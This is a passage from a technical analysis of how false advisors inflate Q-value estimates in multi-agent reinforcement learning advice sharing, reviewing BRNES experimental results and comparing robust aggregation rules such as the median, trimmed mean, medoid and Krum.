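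The rule that discounts advice in proportion to its disagreement with the agent does even worse. With A fixed at 0.4 and V at 0.8, no report could raise the estimate by more than 0.18 in one blend. But one false advisor that keeps reporting 10 raises the estimate for the misleading action past 2.5 on the third blend and holds it at 3.15, higher than the fixed weight of 0.85 allows. As the estimate moves towards the false advice, the disagreement shrinks, so the weight on the advice rises towards one third.

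### How the inflation reaches other states

As with a single blend, the maximum in the learning update passes the inflation on to earlier states. The highest entry in the two-action row is now 2.92 instead of 2.5. One step back, the excess of 0.42 becomes 0.38 at γ = 0.9, or 0.34 at the γ = 0.8 that Hossain and colleagues used. Honest advice about the earlier state would reduce the error there, so that at γ = 0.9 the entry would settle only 0.16 too high. If the false advisors also lie about the earlier state, the two errors add.

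Q-learning has a tendency to overestimate even without attackers. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, trace this to the maximum in the update, which uses the same estimates both to pick the best next action and to value it. An entry that is too high by accident is more likely to be picked, and its error then goes into the target. They cite a result by Thrun and Schwartz from 1993 for a state with m actions and random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The target is then too high by up to

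γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this comes to 0.3 for two actions and 0.81 for twenty.

Van Hasselt and his co-authors prove a lower bound on overestimation that holds whatever the source of the errors. If all m actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates cancel out across the actions but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). False high-value reports are a harsher case, since nothing cancels them. The paper also notes that overestimating every action by the same amount would be harmless, because the ranking would stay the same. Uneven errors do harm because they can change the ranking, and a false advisor can make its errors as uneven as it likes.

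In tests on Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, sometimes overestimated values enormously. In two games where this was extreme, DQN's scores dropped when the overestimation began. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, describe a feedback loop in which overestimates spread backwards to other entries. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) adds that overestimates spread more readily than underestimates because the greedy choice selects for them.

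Double Q-learning, proposed by van Hasselt in 2010, is the classic remedy for overestimation. The agent keeps two tables and updates one of them, chosen at random, after each experience. The table being updated picks the best next action, and the other table estimates that action's value. An accidental overestimate in one table is unlikely to appear in the other, so repeated updates no longer amplify it. The method tends to underestimate slightly instead. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reviews later variants, which average several past networks or take the lowest of several estimates.

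These remedies depend on the estimates having different errors. If the advisee blends the same false advice into both tables, both contain 2.92 for the misleading action, and the target one step back is as inflated as before. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in Double DQN, where the second estimator is an older copy of the first, so the two are correlated and some overestimation remains.

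An advisee could keep advice out of one of its two tables. If the misleading action then had the highest value in the advised table, the target one step back would be computed from that action's value in the other table, 2.0, and would be 1.8. This is below the correct 2.25, but it is the return the agent would get by choosing the misleading action. The inflation would no longer spread to earlier states, though an agent that acted on the advised table would still choose wrongly in the two-action state.

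Combining Q-values can produce an inflated value even when every advisor is honest. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), each advisor learns one part of a task, and the agent acts on the sum of their Q-values. Suppose the agent can stand still or move to one of two goals, each worth 1, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Each advisor assumes that the agent will move to that advisor's goal on the next step, so each values standing still at the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.9, the summed value is 1.8 for standing still and 1 for moving to either goal, so the agent never moves. Advisors that share the advisee's reward function should agree on the next action once they have learned the task, so for them the problem is probably confined to early training.

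### Honest advisors that pass on the lie

The calculations so far treat the honest advisors as if they always reported true values. In most sharing schemes they ask for advice too, so they absorb some of the false reports and repeat them in good faith. Suppose that every honest agent blends as often as the advisee, with the same settings, and that a share φ of the advisors inflate an action's value by B. If the honest agents settle on an error E, the average advice is wrong by φB + (1 − φ)E, and each honest agent keeps a share λ of that:

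E = λ[φB + (1 − φ)E], which gives E = λφB / (1 − λ(1 − φ))

| Byzantine share | Error after one blend | Settled error, honest advisors unaffected | Settled error, honest advisors repeat what they absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03B | 0.11B | 0.21B |
| 40% | 0.06B | 0.23B | 0.35B |

In the running example, B is 8. With one false advisor in five, every honest agent settles at 3.70 for the misleading action, compared with 2.92 when the honest advisors stay accurate. Even an agent that replaced its own estimate with the average of one false advisor and four accurate ones would have only 3.6. The critical share of false advisors for permanent misdirection falls from 10% to 4.4%, or about one in 22. For an untried action, the limit falls from 6% to about 0.2%, because random tries are the only correction to the false value that every agent repeats.

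*QD-Learning* (Kar, Moura and Poor, 2012) presents a method for networks in which each agent sees only its own costs, as a sensor in one part of a building might, but needs values that reflect the average cost across all agents. At each update, an agent moves towards its neighbours' Q-values and towards the value implied by its own latest cost. The paper proves that all agents reach the right values if everyone is honest. The proof requires the weight on the neighbours to fall more slowly than the learning rate, which leads to the extreme case of blending, where the neighbours' influence dominates in the long run.

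Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021), in *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, study a version with a constant weight on the neighbours and a learning rate that falls to zero. They prove that a single agent that keeps repeating one value will draw every honest agent in a connected network to exactly that value. The formula for E gives the same result. As α falls to zero, λ rises to 1 and E approaches φB/φ = B, however small the share of liars. At α = 0.01, one false advisor in five already produces a settled error of 0.75B. Lowering the learning rate normally makes estimates more accurate by averaging out noise, but here it also weakens the only correction to the false value.

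The false values do not have to be constant. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021), the adversary learns values for its own objective, sends them out as usual and ignores the values it receives. All the other agents end up maximising the adversary's objective. The proof covers one adversary and value estimates that are linear in a fixed set of features. It also assumes that the learning rate falls to zero while the weights on neighbours do not, the combination that pushes λ to 1.

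When each agent's costs are private, no algorithm can fully prevent this. Xie, Mou and Sundaram show that an adversary can follow the rules while pretending to have different costs, which makes it indistinguishable from an honest agent with those costs. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) achieves exact convergence against a weaker threat, in which every agent is honest and an attacker corrupts at most F communication links at a time. An agent accepts a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 identical copies, most of them relayed by other agents. This check would not stop a lying advisor, because every copy of its false value would match.

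False values are easier to correct in Q-value sharing, which already assumes that all agents have similar rewards. An agent's own experience is therefore enough to correct them, as long as the advice does not keep overriding that experience.

### How much the simplifications matter

The settled estimates assume, for simplicity, that the advisee gets advice on every visit, that the false advisors always report the same false value, and that the agent values the next state correctly.

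Less frequent advice does less harm. If advice arrives on only a share q of visits, it affects the average estimate as if the advice weight were multiplied by q. When one advisor in five is false and the honest advisors are accurate, the false advisor can no longer keep the misleading action ranked first once q drops below about 0.3. Advice may be much more frequent than that in Hossain and colleagues' framework, because their asking rule, read literally, has the advisee ask on every visit to a state after the hundredth, until its budget runs out.

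If reports have an upper limit, the worst case is a constant lie at that limit. Raising any past report raises the current estimate, so no other sequence of reports can keep the estimate higher.

The false report does not have to come from the same advisor each time. Hossain and colleagues start every agent at a random position in each episode and take advice only from a zone that moves with the advisee, so an attacker seldom stays close to one target. This should keep attackers from crowding around a chosen victim, but it doesn't change their share of the population. If one agent in five is an attacker and the advisors come from the population at random, the advice on the misleading action still averages 3.6 over time, and the estimate fluctuates around 2.92.

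The assumption about next states makes the figures too low. Suppose the false advisors inflate the value of every action in every state by 8, and every entry gets one learning update per blend. The excess E in each entry then satisfies E = λφ × 8 + (1 − λ)γE, even if the honest advisors stay accurate. With one false advisor in five, E is 1.49 instead of 0.92. Lies of that size can't raise the excess any further, and an attacker that reached this limit by inflating everything equally would gain nothing, because the ranking of the actions would not change.

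### Advice weights that shrink

If infrequent advice does less harm, an agent can protect itself by gradually phasing out advice. AdhocTD's asking rule has this effect as a by-product. With v = 0.5, the expected number of requests is about 13 per state over all of training. After that, the agent learns only from its own rewards, and any false value it took in for an action fades as it tries that action.

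Shrinking the advice weight achieves the same thing without a limit on requests. Let c be the advice weight, 1 − w, and let both c and α change with the number of visits n. When both are small, λ is close to c/(c + α), so it goes to zero if c shrinks faster than α. Standard reasoning from stochastic approximation, the theory of estimates that improve through many small noisy corrections, then gives four conditions under which false advice washes out completely:

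- the learning rates add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum;
- the ratio of advice weight to learning rate, c/α, goes to zero;
- reports stay within fixed limits, for example through clipping;
- the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

If the average advice is wrong by b, blending it in with weight c adds roughly c × b to the error. A learning update with learning rate α would add the same amount if its target were wrong by (c/α) × b. Since b is bounded and c/α goes to zero, blending is equivalent to learning from targets whose bias disappears. The learning rates add up to infinity, which erases any past error, and their squares have a finite sum, which makes the random noise average out.

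A lemma in the appendix to Xie, Mou and Sundaram's paper covers a sequence that repeatedly moves a fraction α of the way towards a series of targets. If the fractions add up to infinity, the sequence cannot end up below a level that the targets eventually stay above. By the same argument with the signs reversed, it cannot end up above a level that the targets eventually stay below. Errors in next-state values do not change the outcome, because the discount factor γ shrinks them at every step back.

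Kar and colleagues set the same requirements for the learning rate and for how often each action occurs, but the opposite requirement for the ratio, because their agents cannot learn the average cost without their neighbours. An agent that can learn the task alone can let the influence of advice diminish.

Suppose the advice weight is 0.15/n on the nth visit, while α stays at 0.1. The constant learning rate lets the bias fade, though it also keeps the noise from averaging out. With one false advisor in five, and again ignoring random moves, the agent takes the misleading action on its 6th, 8th, 11th, 15th and 20th visits, and less and less often after that. With a constant advice weight of 0.15, it takes that action on every visit from the third onwards.

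Shrinking the weights faster prevents even these mistakes. With weights of 0.15/n², all the advice an agent ever receives makes up at most 23% of an estimate, even for an action it never tries. If one advisor in five is false, it can then raise the misleading action's estimate by at most 0.37, which is less than the gap. The critical share of false advisors becomes 27%, and it holds for any number of blends as long as the honest advisors stay accurate.

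Shrinking the advice weight with each blend weakens honest advice as much as false advice. If the agent's estimate starts out wrong and all the advisors are honest, twenty blends at a constant advice weight of 0.15 close 96% of the error. If the weight on the nth blend is 0.15/n, twenty blends close 43%. If it is 0.15/n², no number of blends can close more than 23%.

The loss is greatest when an agent has wrongly given up on the best action. If its estimated value for that action has fallen to 0, it needs about 320 visits to recover through its own random tries. Honest advice at a constant weight of 0.15 would make the best action its highest-valued one again in ten visits. But if the error occurs on the agent's hundredth visit, the 0.15/n schedule gives advice a weight of only 0.0015, so the agent has to recover almost entirely through its own tries.

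## What the experiments show as the share of false advisors grows

The calculations predict that an agent with an own weight of 0.85 will be permanently misled if even a modest share of its advisors keep promoting the same bad action. Hossain and colleagues ran the most direct test of blending under attack, using BRNES, the framework that contains the blending rule. With up to 40% of the agents attacking, the others learned more slowly but still learned to reach the goal. Whether they would do so against a more persistent attacker depends on why they succeeded here.

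### The experiments

The agents move left, right, up or down on a grid towards a goal whose position they know. The small grid has 5×5 cells, 5 agents and 1 obstacle. The medium grid has 10×10 cells, 10 agents and 3 obstacles, and the large grid has 30×30 cells, 20 agents and 5 obstacles. Each grid also has one bonus cell. Agents, obstacles and the bonus cell take new random positions at the start of every episode. An episode ends when all the agents have reached the goal or when the number of steps reaches 100 times the grid size.

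Hossain and colleagues compared BRNES with AdhocTD, which shares actions, and with DA-RL, which shares Q-values. They measured the average number of steps to the goal, the average reward and the "time to goal", which is the average learning time in seconds on one laptop. (Da Silva and colleagues use the same name for a number of steps in their football tests.) The times to goal were as follows.

| Grid | Attackers | AdhocTD | DA-RL | BRNES |
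|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | none | 91 | 700 | 552 |
| 5×5 | 20% (1 of 5) | 3,125 | 777 | 585 |
| 5×5 | 40% (2 of 5) | 4,170 | 970 | 754 |
| 10×10 | none | 750 | 1,033 | 1,189 |
| 10×10 | 30% (3 of 10) | 14,846 | 2,470 | 1,598 |
| 10×10 | 40% (4 of 10) | 15,640 | 2,660 | 1,878 |
| 30×30 | none | 45,488 | 71,479 | 61,694 |
| 30×30 | 30% (6 of 20) | 164,853 | 95,173 | 73,741 |
| 30×30 | 40% (8 of 20) | 245,426 | 146,296 | 103,787 |

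On the large grid, BRNES needed about 17 hours without attackers and 29 hours with 40%. AdhocTD needed 68 hours with 40%.

These percentages slightly understate the share of false agents among an honest agent's peers, because the agent doesn't ask itself for advice. At 40% attackers, four of its nine peers are false on the middle grid and two of its four peers on the small one. An agent asks only the peers in its neighbour zone, a square around it that covers roughly the area of four agents, so the share of false advisors varies a lot from one request to the next. In the running example, two false advisors out of four are enough to mislead the advisee in a single blend. If four advisors are drawn at random from the nine peers on the middle grid, at least two of them are false in 40% of requests when three agents attack, and in 64% when four do.

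### Where 8.32 and 1.41 come from

The BRNES paper's headline claim is that its framework is 8.32 times faster than AdhocTD and 1.41 times faster than DA-RL under attack. Both figures come from the middle grid at 40% attackers, where BRNES took 1,878 seconds, AdhocTD 15,640 and DA-RL 2,660. At the same share of attackers, BRNES was 5.5 times faster than AdhocTD on the small grid and 2.4 times faster on the large one, and 1.3 and 1.4 times faster than DA-RL. On the middle grid, its lead shrank as the share of attackers grew from 30% to 40%, from 9.3 to 8.3 times faster than AdhocTD and from 1.5 to 1.4 times faster than DA-RL.

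The 8.32 is mostly due to how badly AdhocTD does. Its time rises to 21 times the attack-free figure on the middle grid and 46 times on the small grid. AdhocTD's only defence against liars is its majority vote, which a few attackers can often win early in training, when honest advisors seldom answer.

DA-RL's procedure makes it less exposed to false advice. An agent that has already visited a neighbouring state uses its own values from there instead of requesting advice, a rule Ye and colleagues designed to save communication. If the agent does request advice and receives it from the same state, it uses the advice to choose its next action but updates its Q-value from the real reward. False advice can therefore waste a move without putting a false value in the agent's Q-table. This is consistent with DA-RL's much smaller slowdown, to 2.6 times its attack-free time on the middle grid, although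 the experiments did not isolate the cause.

BRNES does write advice into the table, and it still had the shortest times whenever there were attackers.

### How fast BRNES itself slows down

With 40% attackers, BRNES took 37% longer than without attackers on the small grid, 58% longer on the middle one and 68% longer on the large one. On the large grid, six attackers added 20% to the time, and two more added another 49 percentage points.

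Later attackers added more time than earlier ones on all three grids. On the small grid, the first attacker added 33 seconds and the second added 169. On the middle grid, the first three added an average of 136 seconds each and the fourth added 280. On the large grid, the first six added about 2,000 seconds each and the last two added about 15,000 each.

Blending should produce this kind of acceleration, because a growing shift exceeds the gap between the actions in more and more states. However, DA-RL does not average advice, and its time on the large grid also jumped when the share of false advisors rose from 30% to 40%, so something about that grid may be responsible. Some of the jump could also be chance, since the paper does not report the number of repeated runs.

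The table shows fairly clearly that 40% is not a safe limit for BRNES. The time was still rising at the highest share of false advisors tested, and on two of the grids most of the rise came with the last increase in that share.

### The price when nobody lies

Without attackers, BRNES is slower than AdhocTD on every grid. It is six times slower on the small grid, 58% slower on the middle one and 36% slower on the large one. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the noise that honest advisors add for privacy and to the extra computation for choosing a neighbour zone and averaging the advice. On the middle grid, BRNES needs about as many steps as AdhocTD, so much of the difference there is probably due to computing time rather than worse decisions.

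The noise itself also slows learning. Hossain and colleagues varied the privacy budget, where a lower budget means more noise, and learning was faster at a budget of 1 than at 0.01. Even a budget of 1 adds a lot of noise. Honest advisors then send a value unchanged only about 30% of the time, compared with 25% if they picked one of the four values at random.

A straight line between the times at zero attackers and at the lowest share tested gives a rough estimate of when the extra time is worthwhile. By this estimate, BRNES overtakes AdhocTD at about 3% attackers on the small grid, 1% on the middle one and 5% on the large one. A single attacker makes up 20%, 10% and 5% of the agents on these grids, so one would be enough to justify BRNES over AdhocTD on the two smaller grids and would bring the two methods about level on the large one.

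### Why the agents still learned

The BRNES agents coped with a 40% share of false advisors, four times the share at which repeated blending permanently misleads the agent in the running example. The most likely explanation is that the attackers shuffled their Q-values among the actions and added noise, so the inflated value landed on different actions at different times. This is an interpretation, since Hossain and colleagues did not also test attackers that always promoted the same action.

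In the running example, if one advisor in five is false and on each request reports 10 for an action it picks at random and the true value for the other, the average advice over many requests is 3.25 for the best action and 2.8 for the misleading one. Both averages are too high, but they still rank the actions correctly. If the false advisor lies consistently, always reporting 10 for the misleading action, the averages are 2.5 and 3.6, and the ranking is wrong every time. An agent facing the random lie may choose badly for a few visits after an unlucky run of reports, but later reports tend to correct the ranking.

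The large-grid results are some indirect evidence that attackers did not consistently promote a step away from the goal. With 30% attackers, BRNES took 20% more time on the large grid and 34% more on the middle one. Attackers who consistently promoted such a step should have done the most damage on the large grid, and at fairly low shares, because many of its cells are far from the goal.

Honest advice in these experiments was also close to a shuffle, because honest advisors sent so few values unchanged. On average, only about 7% of the difference between two actions survives in an honest advisor's report, and none survives in a fully shuffled row. Blending in either kind of row pulls the advisee's values towards one another without favouring any action. Replacing honest advisors with shuffling ones therefore removed little useful information, so the main harm must have come from the noise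 the attackers added.

Another possible reason is that BRNES takes no advice in a state until the agent has visited it 100 times, if the code follows the published settings. On the middle grid with 30% attackers, BRNES's Q-values settled in fewer than 200 episodes, against about 400 for DA-RL and 900 for AdhocTD. To visit every cell 100 times in 200 episodes, an agent would need to average at least 50 steps per episode, and many more if the state also includes obstacle positions. Much of the early learning may have happened without any advice, while AdhocTD's agents asked for it from their first visit. Part of BRNES's lead over AdhocTD could come from this delay rather than from averaging.

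### Where the lies were consistent

Experiments in related settings mostly support this reading. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) tested seven honest and two Byzantine agents that exchanged the parameters of their value estimates. The Byzantine agents always sent the negative of their true parameters. Learning failed with plain averaging when these agents made up 22% of the group.

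No replication of the BRNES experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026, but several newer papers study similar questions. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ten agents learn to move into a formation while an attacker adds a positive offset to every message on one or two of the links to a single agent. Every method compared except the paper's own settled at a lower reward, which the paper attributes to errors that remain after agents combine their neighbours' values. This kind of lasting loss would be expected from repeated blending. In simulations by Lee and Panagou, methods without their filter also failed when an attacker corrupted links. Both papers study corrupted links rather than lying advisors, and neither uses an own weight of 0.85.

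*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) compares the two kinds of error for a learner that watches an expert's results before choosing. One expert sometimes erred by picking at random among the wrong actions, and at worst it gave the learner no benefit. Another erred by acting as if it lived in a particular different world. When that expert was right only rarely, the learner ended up worse off than if it had never watched, because the errors all pointed to the same false conclusion.

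Of the published experiments, the task in Mesto and Cruz (2025), *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, is closest to the missing experiment. A Q-learning agent on a grid takes advice on actions from trained teachers, and wrong advice always names the action that the teacher values lowest. They varied how often advice was available and how often it was right, each from 20% to 100% in steps of 20, with 50 runs for each of the 25 combinations. They report that learning breaks down when either availability or accuracy is below 60%. Because accuracy was tested in steps of 20, the share of wrong advice at which learning breaks down could be anywhere between 40% and 60%, just beyond the range that the BRNES experiments covered. This threshold can't be assumed to apply to blended Q-values, because the goal in their task moves every ten episodes, and the agent consults one teacher at a time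 and performs the advised action outright.

### What the BRNES results leave open

Hossain and colleagues used w = 0.85 throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether a higher own weight would have protected the agents better or only slowed them down. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a follow-up by Hossain and La (2023), used the same rule with w = 0.90 but a different attack. Average steps to goal on the middle grid rose by 51% with 20% attackers and by 64% with 40%.

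The experiments also don't test blending separately from the rest of the framework. BRNES differs from its rivals in its neighbour zone, its privacy noise, its rule for when to ask for advice and how it uses that advice. Its lead of 1.41 over DA-RL could come from any of these. Switching off one feature at a time would have shown how much each contributed.

The most serious omission is a baseline agent that learns alone, which setting w to 1 would have provided. Advice can do more harm than good even without attackers, as AdhocTD's did in the six-by-six grid game. The BRNES table shows that blending beats two methods that were not built to withstand false advisors, but not that blending under attack beats taking no advice. The share of false advisors at which advice becomes worse than none is therefore unknown, and could be below 40%.

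### A test that would settle the matter

A proper test would vary both the weight an agent gives its own estimates and the share of false advisors, and compare every combination with an agent that gets no advice. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) used a similar crossed design for federated Q-learning, varying the number of agents and the level of corruption in four environments. It found that more agents meant less error at every level of corruption. But the corruption never exceeded 1%, so the experiments leave out the range that matters for a small group of robots.

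For blending, one workable design puts eleven agents on the middle grid, so that each honest agent has ten potential advisors and the share can rise in steps of 10%. The main grid of settings would be:

- own weights of 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99, plus 0.50 as a trusting extreme;
- Byzantine shares from 0 to 80%;
- for every share above zero, one set of runs with a consistent lie, which always promotes the same wrong action in a given state, and another with a shuffled lie.

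That makes 85 combinations, all with every advisor in range, clipped reports and no privacy noise. Repeating the w = 0.85 runs once with the neighbour zone and once with privacy noise adds 34, and an agent without advice brings the total to 120. With 50 random seeds each, the test requires 6,000 runs. If each run takes as long as BRNES did on the middle grid with 40% attackers, the test would take about 130 days on one laptop or four days on 32 laptops.

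Experiments should treat the consistency of the lies as a separate variable, because a consistent liar does the most harm to an agent that averages blindly but may be the most useful to one that can recognise it. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a learner receives preferences from several experts and estimates how much to trust each one. Over 200 seeds, it learned to reverse the judgements of an expert that was always wrong, but could only give less weight to one that was wrong some of the time.

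da Silva and colleagues offer a good model for the measurements. Every 20 episodes they froze the Q-tables, switched off random exploration and advice, and let the agents play 100 episodes. This measures what the agents have learned and keeps it apart from whatever their advisors happen to be reporting at the time. They averaged 50 runs per method, included agents without advice, and checked the differences with a significance test. Using the same starting positions and obstacles for each seed across all settings would make small differences easier to detect. Steps and seconds should be reported separately, because seconds mix the quality of the decisions with the cost of computing them.

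Raising w from 0.70 to 0.95 tests the calculations. The change should make a large difference if the damage comes from single blends, but a much smaller one if it comes from repeated blending. If performance under the consistent lie collapses at similar shares of false advisors for both weights, repetition is the problem. If agents with w = 0.95 instead withstand far more liars, the calculations for repeated blending leave out something important.

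### Signs of failure in a run

Someone who trains agents this way will seldom know how many advisors are false. Several signs in the training record can still reveal that advice is doing harm:

- **The learning error stays negative.** In a healthy run, the difference between the target and the estimate averages out to roughly zero. An agent that one false advisor in five has misled in the running example expects 3.02 and gets 2.0, and the error of about −1 returns on every visit.
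- **The Q-values settle but the reward stays low.** Hossain and colleagues treat shrinking changes in the Q-values as a sign of stability, yet a misled agent's values also stop changing once advice and experience balance. The reward has to improve as well.
- **The preferred action changes after a blend and changes back after a learning update.** This alternation appears when the false advisors are almost numerous enough to mislead the agent permanently.
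- **Performance improves when advice stops.** In the running example, a misled agent returns to the best action after six tries of the misleading one. Pausing advice for a few dozen visits is therefore a cheap check.
- **Performance drops in a state soon after advice begins there.** BRNES makes this easy to see, because the agent has 100 visits of its own to compare with.
- **More episodes hit the step limit.** An unfinished episode counts as no longer than the cap, so the average number of steps understates how badly those episodes went.
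- **Runs with different seeds split into good and bad groups.** An average over the two groups can look like a mild slowdown when some agents have learned the task and others have failed completely.

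## Replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean

An average passes on false reports in proportion to the number of advisors who send them, and repeated blending then builds the error into the estimate. A robust aggregation rule weakens this link by giving little or no weight to reports that lie far from the rest. The advisee can keep the blend as it is and change only the number it blends in:

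new estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × robust summary of the advice

The simplest robust summary is the median, the middle report once the advisee has put them all in order. With an even number of reports, it is the average of the two in the middle. The trimmed mean discards the c highest and the c lowest reports and averages the others. If k advisors answer and their ordered reports are x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₖ, then

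trimmed mean = (x_{c+1} + … + x_{k−c}) / (k − 2c)

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) sets c to the number of false inputs the rule has to withstand. At c = 0, the trimmed mean is the plain average. With five reports and c = 2, it drops the two highest and two lowest, which leaves the median. The advisee needs an upper limit on how many advisors lie, but it doesn't need to know which ones.

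### The rules on the running example

Honest advisors report 2.0 for the misleading action and false ones report 10. The rules then summarise the five reports as follows.

| False advisors out of five | Average | Trimmed mean, c = 1 | Median (trimmed mean, c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.67 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 7.33 | 10 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 10 | 10 |

With two false advisors, the median equals the true value, so the estimate stays at 2.0 however often the advisee blends, whereas with the average it would settle at 3.84. The trimmed mean protects the advisee equally well only if c is at least the number of false advisors. At c = 1, one of the two 10s remains and has a third of the weight in the mean.

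A third false advisor moves the median from 2.0 to 10. One blend at w = 0.85 then raises the estimate to 3.2, compared with 2.72 for the average, and after many blends the estimate settles at 6.60 instead of 4.76. The average gets steadily worse with each additional false advisor, while the median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as false advisors are a minority. Clipping is still worthwhile because a false majority can set the median to any value.

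### When honest advisors disagree

The median gives exactly 2.0 in the example because all the honest advisors agree. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a basic test of a robust rule. If more than half of the inputs are honest and all the honest inputs are identical, the rule should return the value they share, as a majority vote would.

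Honest advisors that are still learning report different values, so false reports can shift the median. Blanchard and colleagues note that when false values are a minority, the median always lies between two honest values. It need not lie in the middle of the honest values. If three honest advisors report 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, and two false ones report 10, the median is 2.4, the highest honest report.

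The table shows the mean squared error of each summary when honest errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4 and each liar inflates the value by 8. The earlier calculation of the best advice weight used the same assumptions.

| False advisors out of five | Average | Trimmed mean, c = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 1.58 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 10.72 | 11.13 | 5.10 |
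| 3 | 23.36 | 32.9 | 64 |

If nobody lies, the median's error is 43% larger than the average's, because it uses the other reports only to find the middle. That increase is modest given that the median halves the error when two advisors lie. The trimmed mean is the best choice when c equals the number of liars, but it is slightly worse than the average when there is one more liar than c. An advisee that is unsure of the number of liars should probably choose the median.

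Two liars among five advisors still shift the median upwards by 1.69 on average. This shift is proportional to the standard deviation of the honest reports, so it shrinks as the honest advisors learn, reaching 0.54 when their variance has fallen from 4 to 0.4. With the average, two liars shift the advice by 3.2 for as long as they keep lying.

Using a median also changes what happens when honest advisors pass on false values they have absorbed. Suppose every honest agent blends in the median of its advisors' reports, and liars are always a minority of those advisors. The median then cannot exceed the highest honest report, so blending cannot increase the largest honest error. If every honest agent then tries the action and values the next state correctly, the learning update reduces that error by a tenth, and over repeated rounds the errors shrink toward zero. With the average, one liar in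 five left every honest agent with a permanent error of about a fifth of the inflation.

An action that no agent tries gets no such correction. The largest error in the honest agents' estimates of its value stops growing but doesn't necessarily shrink, so agents still need to explore at random.

### Why no symmetric rule works at one half

Suppose two of four advisors report 2 and the other two report 10. The true value may be 2, with the second pair lying, or 10, with the first pair lying. The reports are identical in both cases, so a symmetric rule, which uses only the values and not who sent them, must give the same answer in both. That answer is wrong by at least 4 in one of them. More liars cannot make the problem easier, since the extra ones could report the truth.

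Just below one half, a solution exists but the guarantees are weak. Allouah and colleagues grade each rule by a coefficient κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average never exceeds κ times the variance of the honest inputs. They prove that with f false inputs out of k, no rule can have a κ below

f / (k − 2f)

With 101 advisors, this minimum is 0.12 for ten liars, 1.9 for forty and 50 for fifty. Disagreement among honest advisors that does little harm when there are few liars can therefore cause large errors when almost half the advisors are liars.

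The coefficient proved for the trimmed mean falls towards zero as the number of liars does, but those for the median and several other rules do not. Nearest neighbour mixing remedies this by first replacing each input with the average of its k − f nearest inputs, itself included, and then applying the robust rule. In the example with two liars, each honest 2.0 stays at 2.0 and each false 10 becomes (10 + 10 + 2)/3 = 7.33, so the median is still 2.0. Mixing helps when honest reports differ, because it brings them closer together before the median is taken.

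An advisee can get past the limit only with information that the liars don't control, such as its own estimate or a record of which advisors have been right before.

### False majorities in small groups

The limit of one half applies to the advisors who answer a particular request, not to the whole population. The middle grid in Hossain and colleagues' experiments gives each honest agent nine potential advisors. If four of them are attackers, they are a 44% minority, and a median over all nine reports is safe. But if only a random five of the nine answer, at least three are attackers in 45 of the 126 possible combinations, or 36%. With three attackers among the nine, the figure is 12%.

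Even 12% is a lot when the agent blends on every visit. A single false majority raises the estimate for the misleading action from 2.0 to 3.2. If honest majorities follow, the agent still acts on values of 2.92, 2.70 and 2.54 on the next three visits, so it makes four wrong choices before returning to the best action. With three attackers, the agent chooses wrongly on about two visits in five, and with four attackers on more than four in five. The median is still better than the average, which would mislead the agent on almost every visit in both cases, but it protects the agent much less than one would expect from the population figures.

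Asking more advisors helps slowly at first. If four of nine peers are attackers, most of the answers from seven randomly chosen peers are still false 28% of the time. It may be better to store the latest report from every peer and take the median of the stored values, although these reports become outdated as the peers learn. The agent also has to recognise its peers, because an attacker answering under several names would be counted several times.

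Sparse networks have the same problem permanently. For this reason, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, calculate the breakdown point within each agent's neighbourhood. In their eight-agent test network, four agents have only one neighbour. Each of these four combines its own value with its neighbour's, so if that neighbour is attacked, half of the agent's inputs are compromised.

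### Choosing one advisor's whole row

The median and the trimmed mean are calculated separately for each action, so the resulting row may combine values from several advisors. Other rules use one advisor's whole row. The medoid, which Bhowmick and colleagues use, is the row with the smallest total distance to all the others. When each row has only one value and the number of rows is odd, the medoid is the same as the median.

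The medoid's use of plain distances matters because, as Blanchard and colleagues show, two colluding attackers can defeat a rule that chooses the input with the smallest sum of squared distances. Suppose three honest advisors report 2, one false advisor reports 10, and the other reports 4, the average of all five reports. The squared distances from 4 add up to 3 × 4 + 36 = 48, and those from 2 add up to 4 + 64 = 68, so the rule chooses the false 4. With plain distances, the sums are 12 and 10, so the medoid is the honest 2.

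Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, still uses squared distances but leaves out distant inputs. It scores each input by the sum of its squared distances to its k − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where k is the number of advisors and f the number of liars, and chooses the input with the lowest score. An attacker far from the rest then can't affect the honest inputs' scores. The guarantee requires 2f + 2 < k, so it covers only one liar among five advisors and needs at least seven advisors to cover two. With two liars out of five, each score would depend on a single nearest neighbour. The two false 10s would be identical, as would the honest reports, so all five would score zero and Krum would break the tie by choosing the advisor with the lowest identification number.

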